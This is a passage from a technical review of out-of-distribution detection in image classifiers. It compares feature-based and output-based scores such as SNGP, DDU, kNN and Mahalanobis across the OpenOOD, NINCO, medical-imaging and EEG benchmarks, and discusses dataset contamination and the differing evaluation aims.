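A ResNet-50 turns 224×224×3 = 150,528 pixel values into 2,048 features. Smith, Huang and colleagues (2021) proved in *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* that no mapping to fewer dimensions can be bi-Lipschitz. Around any image where the network is differentiable, a tiny change in any of at least 150,528 − 2,048 = 148,480 independent directions leaves the features almost unchanged. Many such steps can lead far from the original image while barely changing the features.

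Individual layers can map different inputs to the same output. A layer with stride 2 keeps every second position, so it turns both 1, 0, 1, 0 and 1, 1, 1, 1 into 1, 1. Global average pooling gives the same feature vector h for any two final feature maps with equal channel averages. In the original ResNet design, the ReLU after each addition erases differences between negative values by setting them all to zero.

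Smith and colleagues offer another explanation for why distance-preserving training might work. Downsampling mainly destroys high frequencies, which are rapid changes from pixel to pixel, while low frequencies, which are gradual changes across the image, can survive. They prove a lower bound on low-frequency distances if g shrinks distances and the difference between the two inputs consists mainly of low frequencies at every layer.

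Smith and colleagues tested this on small wide residual networks trained on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures. The frequency condition held for 86% of the images but only 18% to 54% of the time at later layers. Yet g shrank low-frequency distances in every case they tested when they forced c below 1, and in 86% to 100% of cases, depending on the block, without any constraint. Ordinary residual networks may therefore already preserve much of what the constraint is meant to protect, at least for natural images. Smith and colleagues could still construct pairs of distant images with similar features by searching for them.

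### SNGP

Liu, Lin and colleagues (a different group from the one that proposed the energy score) introduced the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP) in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020). SNGP makes two changes to a network.

The first is spectral normalisation of the hidden layers. The spectral norm λ of a weight matrix A is the largest factor by which A can lengthen a vector. After each training step, if λ exceeds a chosen limit s, the method shrinks the weights:

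A′ = (s / λ) A

The second change replaces the linear head with an approximate Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. The new head computes 1,024 cosines of random combinations of the features and learns weights for them. Since a cosine stays between −1 and 1, the logits can't grow without limit as h moves away from the training data, as they can with a linear head.

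The detection score is

C / (C + Σₖ exp(zₖ))

for C classes, with higher values for less familiar images. The sum is the exponential of the energy, so this score ranks images in the same order as energy computed from the same logits.

Liu and colleagues tested each change separately on a 28-layer wide residual network and averaged the results over ten training runs. The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPR), where higher is better. AUPR depends on the proportion of OOD images in the test, so these figures aren't comparable with AUROCs.

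| Network | CIFAR-10, SVHN | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, SVHN | CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.1% | 83.5% | 88.2% | 74.5% |
| Spectral normalisation only | 97.4% | 85.9% | 87.9% | 74.5% |
| Gaussian process only | 97.6% | 88.7% | 87.6% | 74.6% |
| Both (SNGP) | 99.0% | 90.5% | 92.3% | 80.1% |

The first dataset in each heading is the training set. With CIFAR-100, neither change helped alone, but the two together raised the AUPR by about four and six points. This is plausible because a head that responds to distance needs features that preserve it, and preserving distance does little good unless the head uses it. Comparing only the first and last rows would have hidden this interaction.

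It's less clear that the bi-Lipschitz guarantee explains the gain. The proof needs c below 1, but Liu and colleagues set the limit at s = 6 for this network because tighter limits on convolutional layers hurt accuracy. With such a loose limit, the proof gives no positive lower bound. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) also points out that SNGP leaves batch normalisation, which also rescales distances, unconstrained. SNGP also used a smaller learning rate than the network's original recipe and 250 passes through the data instead of 200.

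### Deep Deterministic Uncertainty

Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, kept spectral normalisation but dropped the Gaussian process. Their method, DDU, trains a residual network with an ordinary softmax head, then fits a Gaussian to the penultimate features of each class. The score is the log of the total density:

log (sum over classes k of πₖ × density of h under Gaussian k)

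where πₖ is the class's share of the training data. Unlike in the standard Mahalanobis score, each class has its own covariance matrix.

DDU also changes the network so that it loses less information. Where a ResNet halves the resolution, the usual shortcut keeps only one position in each 2×2 patch, while DDU's shortcut averages all four. DDU also replaces the ReLU with a leaky version that multiplies negative values by 0.01 rather than setting them to zero.

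The following AUROCs, averaged over 25 runs of a wide residual network, show the effect of the constraint separately from that of the score. Softmax entropy, −Σ pₖ log pₖ, is a score computed from the network's output probabilities, and it is high when they are spread over many classes.

| Training set and OOD set | Entropy, unconstrained | Density, unconstrained | Entropy, constrained | Density, constrained |
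|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 94.4% | 96.1% | 94.1% | 97.9% |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 89.4% | 90.9% | 90.0% | 91.3% |
| CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | 88.4% | 90.6% | 89.1% | 91.1% |
| CIFAR-100, SVHN | 77.4% | 87.5% | 85.4% | 87.5% |
| CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | 81.5% | 78.1% | 82.6% | 83.1% |

With CIFAR-10, the density beat entropy even without the constraint, which added at most two points. The constraint made a larger difference with CIFAR-100. On Tiny ImageNet, it raised the density's AUROC by five points, from below entropy's to slightly above it. On SVHN, it left the density's AUROC unchanged but raised entropy's by eight points, which removed most of the density's advantage over entropy. Constraining the features therefore also improved the output probabilities, so better detection after retraining isn't necessarily evidence for scoring the features.

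Mukhoti and colleagues also retrained SNGP. On CIFAR-10 with SVHN as the OOD set, its AUROC was 94.0%, slightly below the ordinary network's 94.4%. They scored SNGP by the entropy of its averaged probabilities, so the result doesn't directly contradict the original experiment, but it suggests that SNGP's large gain on SVHN depends on the choice of score and metric.

DDU also did best on ImageNet-O, a set of images that ImageNet classifiers tend to assign to a known class with high confidence. With a ResNet-50, it reached an AUROC of 59.4%, against 53.9% for energy and 50.7% for entropy. All the methods did much worse on ImageNet-O than on the CIFAR tests.

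### Shortcuts or spectral normalisation?

Mukhoti and colleagues suspect that the residual connections matter more than spectral normalisation. They trained VGG-16, a convolutional network without shortcuts, on CIFAR-10. The feature density had an AUROC of 89.3% on SVHN without spectral normalisation and 89.6% with it, far below the wide residual network's 96.1% and 97.9%. The small effect on VGG-16 makes sense, since spectral normalisation sets no lower limit on distances without a shortcut. But VGG-16 is also less accurate and differs in other ways, so the gap between the two networks doesn't show the effect of shortcuts alone.

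Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann (2023), in *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods*, tested the constraints more directly by training ResNet-18s with no distance constraint, with residual connections only, and with residual connections plus spectral limits. The constraints reduced feature collapse, mostly through the residual connections. The constraints also improved detection on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but not significantly on CIFAR-100 or Camelyon, a set of tissue images.

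The constraints also made the classifiers less accurate on shifted versions of familiar data. For example, forcing a digit classifier to preserve colour made it worse at reading digits with unfamiliar colours. The sensitivity that helps a network detect unfamiliar inputs can also make it worse at recognising familiar objects under new conditions.

Another way to preserve information is to train the network to reconstruct its input from the features. Charpentier and colleagues found that this neither prevented collapse in their toy examples nor improved OOD detection. Postels and colleagues report that some methods of regularising the features were only weakly related to detection performance.

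More varied pre-training data had a larger effect. Charpentier and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with a Gaussian process head on CIFAR-100, starting from weights pre-trained on either CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. The average detection result was 81.7% with CIFAR-100 pre-training and 90.2% with ImageNet pre-training. The photographs in STL-10, one of the five OOD sets, come from ImageNet, so part of the gain may come from pre-training on similar images.

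Distance to the training data can still be a useful signal. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), a later paper on SNGP, argues for combining it with distance to the decision boundary.

### Contrastive training

Instead of limiting how much each layer can change distances, contrastive training sets a target for the distances themselves. Supervised contrastive training pulls images of the same class together and pushes other images away. For an image i and another image p of the same class, the loss is

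−log [exp(sᵢₚ / τ) / Σₐ exp(sᵢₐ / τ)]

where s is the cosine similarity and the sum covers all other images in the batch. The loss averages this over all choices of p. With τ = 0.1, the value that Sun and colleagues used, an image with a similarity of 0.9 counts e⁴ ≈ 55 times as much in the sum as one with a similarity of 0.5. The training therefore pushes hardest against images of other classes that are already close.

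The loss compares 128-dimensional projections of h, but Sun and colleagues discarded the projection after training and scored h itself, which gave better detection. They trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 and measured the average FPR95 over five OOD sets. SSD+ applies the Mahalanobis distance to contrastively trained features.

| Score | Cross-entropy training | Contrastive training |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 37.9% | 16.5% (SSD+) |
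| kNN | 29.2% | 11.1% |

In this experiment, the training method affected FPR95 more than the choice between the two feature scores. Switching from ordinary to contrastive training lowered FPR95 by 21 points for the Mahalanobis distance and 18 for kNN. Switching from the Mahalanobis distance to kNN lowered it by 9 points with ordinary training and 5 with contrastive training.

Contrastive training improved detection on average but made it much worse in one case. With the Mahalanobis score, the share of iSUN scene photographs wrongly accepted as in-distribution rose from 6.0% after ordinary training to 33.6% after contrastive training. A smaller reversal occurred on ImageNet, where contrastive training of a ResNet-50 lowered kNN's average FPR95 from 54.7% to 38.5% but raised it on textures from 10.9% to 15.6%. Pulling each class's features together can evidently remove some of the differences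 that made an OOD set easy to detect.

Besides using a different loss, the contrastive ResNet-18 trained for 500 epochs, compared with 100 for the ordinary network, and reached 95.1% accuracy, compared with 94.2%. Training an ordinary network for 500 epochs would show how much of the gain came from the longer training.

Contrastive training may also help output-side scores. Energy's average FPR95 was 39.6% on Park and colleagues' contrastively trained ResNet-50, compared with 58.4% on Sun and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-50. This comparison across separate studies isn't controlled, but it suggests that good features can also lead to good logits.

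CIDER, proposed by Ming, Sun and colleagues (2022) in *How to Exploit Hyperspherical Embeddings for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, makes the target more explicit with a loss that pulls normalised features towards a central direction for their class and pushes these directions apart. Its results in OpenOOD v1.5 were weaker than the contrastive training gains above would suggest. It performed about as well as kNN on an ordinary ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10's near-OOD sets, and clearly worse on CIFAR-100's.

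The choice of OOD sets may explain part of the difference. Most of the sets that Sun and colleagues averaged over contain scenes, textures or house numbers, which are easier to separate from ten tight clusters than new kinds of object are. With CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, their contrastively trained CIFAR-10 network still had an FPR95 of 38.8% with kNN and 45.5% with SSD+.

### Training with normalised features

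A simpler change is to divide h by its length before the classifier head during training:

z = W(h / ‖h‖) + b

When features are normalised during training, doubling the penultimate-layer feature vector h leaves the logits unchanged, so the network can't reduce its loss by making h longer. The gradient of the loss with respect to h is always at right angles to h, so training has to improve the direction of h instead. Mahalanobis++ and kNN also normalise features, but only after training, so they don't change the network.

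Haas, Yolland and Rabus (2022), in *Linking Neural Collapse and L2 Normalization with Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, made this change to ResNets. This substantially improved detection on the DDU benchmark, and the networks needed far less training. The worst results across random initializations also improved, which matters to anyone who trains only one network.

Normalisation improved detection and made neural collapse appear earlier in training. This fits the idea that tighter classes leave more room for OOD features, but it doesn't establish that collapse caused the improvement. Normalisation also changed the feature lengths and the gradients, and either change could have improved detection without the tighter classes.

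### Controlling the degree of neural collapse

*Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) varies the degree of neural collapse within a network trained on 100 ImageNet classes. The network has an encoder followed by a projector, which is a further set of layers before the head. One version fixes the head's weights in the evenly spaced arrangement that neural collapse would produce. The table compares the encoder's features with the projector's in that version. Within-class spread is relative to the distances between classes, and transfer error is the error in classifying another dataset's images from the features. Both errors are averages over eight datasets.

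| Features | Within-class spread | Detection error | Transfer error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 3.79 | 90.6% | 57.4% |
| Projector | 0.09 | 69.5% | 84.4% |

The more collapsed features were better for detecting unfamiliar images but worse for telling those images' classes apart. If a network puts all birds in one compact cluster, an unfamiliar object may fall outside it, but the features no longer distinguish one species from another. The detection advantage also varied by dataset. The detection error on CIFAR-100 fell from 99.0% in the encoder to 26.5% in the projector, but on photographs of pets it rose from 86.5% to 96.1%.

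This comparison is between two layers of one network, which differ in depth as well as in collapse. Sun and colleagues found the opposite for kNN, which detected OOD images better from the penultimate features than from the projection after them. Projector features aren't always better for detecting OOD images, so the way the projector was trained must matter.

One experiment compared separately trained networks with either a fixed head or a learned one. With the learned head, the projector's within-class spread rose from 0.09 to 0.39 and its transfer error fell from 84.4% to 66.4%, as expected if collapse harms transfer. But in the encoder, the spread fell from 3.79 to 2.18, and the transfer error still fell, from 57.4% to 41.9%. The encoder's features became both more collapsed and more useful for new classes, so the degree of collapse alone can't explain how well features transfer.

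## Common benchmarks: features against output probabilities

A benchmark applies many scores to the same trained networks under the same rules, without retraining the networks. Many recent method papers on image classifiers follow the protocol of OpenOOD v1.5, the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues.

### The OpenOOD v1.5 protocol

Zhang and colleagues trained three ResNet-18s on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, using standard cross-entropy loss for 100 epochs, and averaged the results. For ImageNet-1K, the full dataset with 1,000 classes, they used a single pretrained ResNet-50 from torchvision with 76.2% accuracy, so the ImageNet-1K results do not show how much detection performance varies between training runs.

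Every benchmark has a near-OOD and a far-OOD group. CIFAR-100 has the same groups as CIFAR-10, except that CIFAR-10 replaces CIFAR-100 as an OOD set. For both ImageNet benchmarks, the near-OOD group contains SSB-hard, with 49,000 photographs from 980 classes of the larger ImageNet collection, and NINCO, a smaller set checked by hand. The far-OOD group contains iNaturalist plants, textures and OpenImage-O, a varied collection of photographs.

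Many scores have settings, such as k in kNN. The benchmark uses the setting with the best AUROC on validation images and keeps it for all the test sets. For CIFAR, the validation images are 1,000 ID images and the held-out Tiny ImageNet images. For ImageNet, they are 5,000 ID images and 1,763 images from OpenImage-O. These images are separate from the test images, but some test images also come from Tiny ImageNet and OpenImage-O. A user with no OOD examples might do somewhat worse than the benchmark suggests, except with a score like the MSP, which has no settings.

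### Results on CIFAR and ImageNet

The table gives AUROCs for four output-side or mixed scores (MSP, energy, ReAct and ASH) and four that measure where h lies relative to the training features. ViM belongs to the second group but also includes the energy.

| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-200, far | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
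| MSP | 88.0% | 90.7% | 83.3% | 90.1% | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 91.2% | 82.5% | 90.9% | 75.9% | 89.5% |
| ReAct | 87.1% | 90.4% | 81.9% | 92.3% | 77.4% | 93.7% |
| ASH | 75.3% | 78.5% | 82.4% | 93.9% | 78.2% | 95.7% |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2% | 89.7% | 61.9% | 74.7% | 55.4% | 74.3% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.8% | 92.2% | 82.6% | 88.1% | 77.0% | 86.4% |
| kNN | 90.6% | 93.0% | 81.6% | 93.2% | 71.1% | 90.2% |
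| ViM | 88.7% | 93.5% | 78.7% | 91.3% | 72.1% | 92.7% |

On CIFAR-10, kNN beat the MSP on both near-OOD and far-OOD images, by far more than the variation between training runs (about 0.2 points on the near-OOD sets). On CIFAR-100, both scored about 80% on near-OOD images, and kNN led by 82.4% to 77.8% on far-OOD images. On ImageNet-1K, kNN did worse than the MSP on near-OOD images but better on far-OOD images.

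kNN's near-OOD lead over the MSP fell as the number of classes grew, from 2.6 points with 10 classes to −0.1 with 100, −1.8 with 200 and −4.9 with 1,000. A possible reason is that the linear classifier head makes the probabilities depend on more of h when there are more classes, so a score that uses h directly has less to add. At least 98% of the feature directions have no effect on the probabilities of a ten-class ResNet-18, compared with 81% for 100 classes, 61% for 200, and 51% for the 1,000-class ResNet-50. More classes also occupy more of the feature space, which makes a new kind of object more likely to land near a familiar one.

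This can only be part of the explanation. The images, their resolution and the final network changed along with the number of classes, and kNN's far-OOD lead did not shrink, at 2.2, 4.6, 3.0 and 5.0 points.

The plain Mahalanobis score was below the MSP in every column and barely better than chance on ImageNet-1K's near-OOD sets. The relative version stayed within two points of the MSP on the near-OOD sets of all four benchmarks, as expected, since it depends only on the logits of a Gaussian classifier.

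ASH led this group on ImageNet-1K but came last on CIFAR-10. It edits the features and then passes them through the head, so its success on ImageNet is evidence for combining features and outputs rather than choosing one.

### Newer results and other networks

Most of these scores date from 2022 or earlier, and better ones have appeared since. For example, SCALE outperforms ASH on both of ImageNet-1K's OOD groups in the 2026 tables of Yahiaoui and colleagues. OpenOOD's public leaderboard, *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), covers more than 35 methods and their combinations and is open to new methods.

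Changing how a network is trained can help as much as using a better scoring function. Zhang and colleagues tested ASH on a ResNet-50 trained with AugMix, which blends each training image with distorted copies of itself. AugMix raised the near-OOD AUROC of ASH from 78.2% to 82.2% and that of the MSP from 76.0% to 77.5%. On CIFAR-10, LogitNorm, which normalises the logits during training and testing, reached AUROCs of 92.3% (near-OOD) and 96.7% (far-OOD) without measuring any distance between features, better than kNN on an ordinary network. On ImageNet-1K, however, LogitNorm did worse than the MSP on near-OOD images.

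The October 2026 paper *Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* compares its method mainly with other activation-editing methods, including several successors to SCALE. In its results, the performance of these methods varies widely with the network. Across ten ImageNet classifiers, including both convolutional networks and transformers, SCALE's average AUROC ranged from 50.8% to 90.4%, with a mean of 71.3%.

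*Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) gives results for a small Swin transformer on the same five OOD sets. The MSP averaged 82.5%, SCALE 71.1%, and ASH 45.4%, which is worse than guessing. With this network, kNN had a lower FPR95 than the MSP on four of the five sets, including NINCO, where its FPR95 was higher than the MSP's on the ResNet-50. Results from one ResNet-50 are therefore a poor basis for choosing a score for another classifier.

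### Familiar objects in the OOD sets

An OOD test set is supposed to contain no object from the training classes. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, checked this for ImageNet by looking through 400 random images from each of the common sets. They left out unclear cases and found the following shares of images with an object from one of the 1,000 classes:

| OOD set | Images containing an ImageNet object |
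|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of the overlap comes from similar class names, such as "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet. The rest is accidental. For example, the stripes in a texture photograph may belong to a zebra, and a photograph of a table knife may also show a plate.

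Contamination limits how well even a perfect detector can do. Suppose the detector ranks every truly OOD image below all ID images and gives the contaminated images the same scores as other ID images. On SSB-hard, its AUROC would be

0.416 × 50% + 0.584 × 100% = 79.2%

and its FPR95 would be 0.95 × 41.6% = 39.5%. ASH's AUROC of 72.9% on SSB-hard, as Yahiaoui and colleagues list it, is much closer to that limit than to 100%. The limit is approximate, since OpenOOD uses 980 of the 1,000 SSB-hard classes and the 400 images are only a sample.

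A detector can also beat the limit by failing to recognise the familiar objects, so contamination can give a weaker classifier a better score. Bitterwolf and colleagues show a photograph of an almost empty desert road with a pole beside it. A vision transformer recognised the pole, which is an ImageNet class, and the benchmark counted its confidence as an error. A ResNet-50 assigned high confidence to no class, so the benchmark counted the image as correctly rejected.

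Removing contaminated images lowers FPR95 more for some scores than for others. With a vision transformer, removing them from Places lowered FPR95 by 19.6 points for the MSP and 26.3 points for the feature-based Mahalanobis score. On Species, a set of plants, animals and fungi in which 57% of the images were contaminated, the reductions were 25.6 and 33.2 points. The uncleaned sets therefore understated the Mahalanobis score's performance relative to the MSP, at least on that transformer.

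### NINCO and simple synthetic images

Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects") to avoid this problem. They chose 64 classes, inspected every image by hand with a classifier's top five predictions shown for reference, and removed any that contained or might contain an ImageNet object. This left 5,879 images.

Cleaner data did not reverse the near-OOD results for ResNets. On a ResNet-50 with 80.4% accuracy, the average FPR95 over the 64 classes was 72.4% for the MSP, 77.9% for kNN and 85.9% for Mahalanobis. Relative Mahalanobis did slightly better than the MSP, at 69.5%. The best result, 62.1%, came from a softmax over the cosines between h and each class mean. This score uses neither the head nor the length of h, so the poor results for kNN and Mahalanobis are weak evidence against the features themselves.

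An average over 64 classes can hide large failures. A vision transformer with the Mahalanobis score had the best average of any combination, yet it accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, which networks often confuse with sea lions, and 84% of the doughnuts, which they confuse with bagels. Networks can learn to tell the fur seals from sea lions, since a transformer trained on the larger ImageNet collection, which has a class for fur seals, identified 92% of them correctly.

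Bitterwolf and colleagues also tested detectors on 17 kinds of simple synthetic image, and counted a test as failed if the detector accepted more than 10% of the images. ViM, Mahalanobis and relative Mahalanobis each failed several tests on at least 21 of 26 classifiers, while the cosine to the nearest class mean did so on only seven. With a ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, the Mahalanobis score accepted every plain black, white and grey image, while the MSP accepted none. A broken or covered camera can produce a black image, so a good average on photographs isn't enough to recommend a score.

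### Biased selection, resizing and tuning

*ImageNet-O* is biased in another way, because it contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 had assigned to a known class with high confidence. This selection puts the MSP at a disadvantage and may partly explain DDU's lead over softmax entropy on this set.

Differences in image processing can help a detector too. Resized versions of LSUN and Tiny ImageNet were common in earlier work, but Zhang and colleagues left them out because the resizing had created obvious artefacts that made the images easy to detect. They also surveyed the test sets in more than 100 papers and found no consistent choice, with several papers using sets that had known problems.

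*ImageNet-OOD* (2023) tested how far detectors rely on differences in appearance. The dataset's images resemble ImageNet's in style, and people removed ambiguous classes by hand. It has 31,807 images from 637 classes, according to *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025). Many modern detectors responded more to changes in style or quality than to new classes, and many lost their improvements on this dataset. A detector's gain on textures or scenes may therefore come partly from the appearance of those images.

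Tuning on the test data inflated some of Lee and colleagues' Mahalanobis results. That is easier to prevent than the advantage of knowing roughly what the OOD images will look like, which remains even when the test classes are kept separate. Outlier exposure, which trains the network on extra OOD images, raised the near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-100 to 88.3%, but the extra images resembled Tiny ImageNet, one of the two near-OOD test sets. On far-OOD images, which looked quite different, it reached 81.4%, slightly less than kNN achieved without such training.

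### Blurred and restyled ID images

The standard tests use ordinary ID photographs. Zhang and colleagues also ran "full-spectrum" tests, in which the ID images include shifted versions that the detector should still accept. For ImageNet-1K, they added 10,000 images with noise, blur and other corruptions, a set of drawings and other artistic depictions of the classes, and a set of newly collected photographs.

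The near-OOD AUROC of most detectors fell by more than ten points. The table compares the MSP with two scores that use the features, SHE and GradNorm. SHE compares h with a stored template for each class, and GradNorm combines the size of h with how far the class probabilities are from being equal.

| Score | Near, standard | Near, full-spectrum | Far, standard | Far, full-spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
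| MSP | 76.0% | 60.8% | 85.2% | 72.3% |
| SHE | 73.8% | 61.2% | 90.9% | 83.0% |
| GradNorm | 73.0% | 62.7% | 90.3% | 83.5% |

Both feature scores lost fewer points than the MSP. On near-OOD images, they started behind it and ended slightly ahead. The opposite result would also have been plausible, since features can respond to changes in style that don't matter for the label. Neither feature score measures the distance to the nearest training images, so kNN and Mahalanobis could behave differently.

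The ID test set has about 45,000 ordinary and 50,000 shifted images, and its overall AUROC is the weighted average of the AUROCs for the two groups. For the MSP, the drop from 76.0% to 60.8% therefore implies an AUROC of about 47% on the shifted images alone. This means that a random shifted image of a familiar class had a higher MSP than a random near-OOD image slightly less than half the time.

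Zhang and colleagues call this undesirable because a person wouldn't mark such images as new. But the classifier's accuracy fell from 76.2% on the ordinary images to 54.4% on the mixture, which implies about 35% on the shifted ones. If the network mislabels about two in three shifted images, it is sensible to reject many of them, even though they count as familiar under the label test.

Training with AugMix, which makes the training images more varied, raised SHE's full-spectrum near-OOD AUROC from 61.2% to 69.7% and the MSP's from 60.8% to 63.1%.

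### Medical images

*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) tested whether detectors could tell shifted ID images from ordinary ones, instead of merging the two, because a hospital may want to know that a scan came from an unfamiliar machine.

They compared 24 post-hoc scores on three classification tasks:

- In MIDOG, the network sorts small crops of stained tissue into dividing cells, lookalikes and other tissue. The near-OOD images come from other types of cancer, some of them in dogs.
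- In PhaKIR, it identifies the instrument in frames from gallbladder operations, with six instruments and a "no instrument" class. The near-OOD frames show other instruments.
- In OASIS-3, it separates brain scans of healthy people from those of people with Alzheimer's disease. The near-OOD scans include strokes, tumours and a different type of scan.

The networks started from weights pre-trained on ImageNet or, for the brain scans, on videos. Gutbrod and colleagues tuned the scores on separate near-OOD images. The table gives near-OOD AUROCs.

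| Score | MIDOG | PhaKIR | OASIS-3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, all layers | 91.8% | 97.1% | 99.5% | 96.1% |
| ViM | 62.7% | 81.1% | 98.4% | 80.7% |
| Mahalanobis, penultimate features | 63.2% | 76.5% | 96.2% | 78.6% |
| kNN | 61.6% | 55.4% | 97.7% | 71.6% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 52.2% | 67.7% | 71.7% | 63.9% |
| ASH | 56.0% | 40.2% | 76.5% | 57.6% |
| MSP | 55.9% | 50.2% | 53.5% | 53.2% |
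| Energy | 56.9% | 40.2% | 49.4% | 48.8% |

This ranking is nearly the reverse of the one on ImageNet-1K. Plain Mahalanobis rose from last to second among the eight OpenOOD scores, and ASH fell from first to sixth. Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that medical images vary less and belong to fewer classes, which may give more compact features.

The small number of classes could also matter more directly, because with two classes the softmax depends only on the difference between the two logits. Relative Mahalanobis likewise depends on a single difference. On the brain scans, it scored 71.7%, while plain Mahalanobis, which also uses all the other directions, scored 96.2%. This fits the CIFAR and ImageNet results, in which kNN did best relative to the MSP when there were few classes.

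The all-layer score needs more caution, partly because it learned its layer weights from OOD examples. It was almost perfect when the cell type, scanner and species all differed from the training data, but much worse when only the cell type differed and the laboratory and scanner were the same. Gutbrod and colleagues conclude that much of its success comes from differences in how the images were made. Early layers are sensitive to the same kind of difference in photographs.

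The output-side scores failed on the surgical frames because the network was more confident about unfamiliar instruments than about familiar ones. When it predicted "grasper", its average probability was 79% on ID frames and 94% on frames with robotic instruments from another dataset. The features of those frames also lay near the grasper class, which may be why kNN did only a little better than chance on PhaKIR. The Mahalanobis score did better, possibly because it magnifies deviations in low-variance directions.

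Feature scores didn't have a large lead on every benchmark. On PhaKIR's far-OOD images, from bowel examinations and eye surgery, Mahalanobis scored 51.5%, ViM 55.3% and kNN 37.8%. The test itself may be part of the difficulty. The network confidently classified the bowel images as "no instrument", which is correct for most of them, since only ten of the 1,000 images show an instrument.

### Detecting errors instead of unfamiliar images

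Other studies test whether a score can detect wrong predictions, counting both misclassified images from known classes and images from unknown classes as failures. They usually measure this by the area under the risk–coverage curve, where lower is better. To calculate it, one sorts the images from most to least confident, finds the error rate among the first one, two, three and so on, and averages these rates. If the sorted predictions are right, right, wrong, right, the error rates are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, and the average is 14.6%.

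In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) judged confidence scores on all sources of failure together and found that the MSP was the best overall.

*Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) also found that no advanced score consistently beat softmax confidence across its datasets. It concentrated on misclassified images, and on each dataset some scores detected errors with an AUROC above 75%. *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (2023) used the risk–coverage measure on chest X-rays, skin photographs, cell microscopy and lung scans. It mainly compared the MSP, entropy, confidence scores learned during training, and scores from repeated predictions with parts of the network randomly switched off. No score beat the MSP across all sources of failure, according to the summary by Claros-Olivares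 and Brockmeier.

This doesn't contradict OpenMIBOOD as directly as it seems to. None of the scores in that comparison measures distances between feature vectors, and the networks were DenseNets and an EfficientNet. The studies also reward different behaviour:

| Image | Full-spectrum OpenOOD | OpenMIBOOD | Failure detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar class, shifted image, right prediction | Accept | Flag | Accept |
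| Familiar class, shifted image, wrong prediction | Accept | Flag | Flag |
| Familiar class, ordinary image, wrong prediction | Accept | Accept | Flag |
| New class | Flag | Flag | Flag |

Suppose a system receives 900 familiar images and 100 images from unknown classes. It misclassifies 90 of the familiar images, and it can reject 100 images in total. Score A rejects the 100 unknown images, which leaves 90 errors among the 900 accepted images. Score B rejects 80 of the misclassified images and 20 unknown ones, which also leaves 90 errors, made up of 10 misclassified familiar images and 80 unknown ones. The two scores prevent the same number of errors, even though A is a perfect OOD detector and B is a poor one. If unknown images were rarer, B would prevent more errors than A.

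The difference in aim explains why the MSP can rank first in one study and near the bottom in another. ImageNet-1K and OpenMIBOOD both count flagging near-OOD images as correct, so aim can't explain why their results on those images differ. The number of classes, the pre-training and the images themselves are more likely causes.

### Brain recordings with both aims measured

Bomatter and Gouk measured both aims on the same electroencephalography (EEG) data, which are recordings of electrical activity from the scalp. One of their datasets, TUAB, has recordings labelled normal or abnormal from more than 2,300 people. They trained a convolutional network on two-second segments and distorted the test segments by changing the sampling rate, shuffling the channels, changing the reference electrode or filtering out slow or fast activity.

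The Mahalanobis score, computed on features after global average pooling as in a ResNet, detected some of the distortions better than the MSP, which was mostly close to chance. Over two datasets, the Mahalanobis score's AUROC was 79% to 93% for changes of reference electrode. It was only 15% to 35% for filters that removed slow activity, so the filtered segments lay closer to the class means than ordinary ones did. This resembles the score's failure on plain black images, and weak activation may be the cause here too.

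The most reliable detector, SITN, uses a separate generative model of the recordings instead of the classifier. The model turns each segment into noise, and SITN checks whether that noise looks as expected. The next table shows the results when Bomatter and Gouk let each method reject segments before classification. The mixed test adds a resampled copy of every ordinary segment.

| Rejection by | Ordinary: accepted | Ordinary: accuracy | Mixed: accepted | Mixed: accuracy |
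|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 80.5% | 100% | 67.5% |
| MSP | 88.1% | 83.8% | 89.2% | 69.3% |
| SITN | 98.5% | 80.8% | 49.5% | 80.7% |
| Both | 86.9% | 84.1% | 43.7% | 84.1% |

The MSP detected ambiguous segments among the ordinary ones but missed most of the resampled ones. SITN did the reverse, and using both kept accuracy at 84.1% in both tests. Bomatter and Gouk suspect that scores based on output probabilities look better on image benchmarks partly because these mostly test new classes rather than changes in recording or processing.

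The penultimate features were a poor substitute for the generative model here. On the same resampled segments, the AUROC was 98.9% for SITN, 65.4% for the Mahalanobis score and 38.3% for the MSP.

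## Surveys of many trained models

When a benchmark tests every score on one ResNet-50, a score may do well because it is good in general or only because it suits that network. Larger studies run the same scores on many trained networks to tell these apart.

### Forty-four ImageNet classifiers

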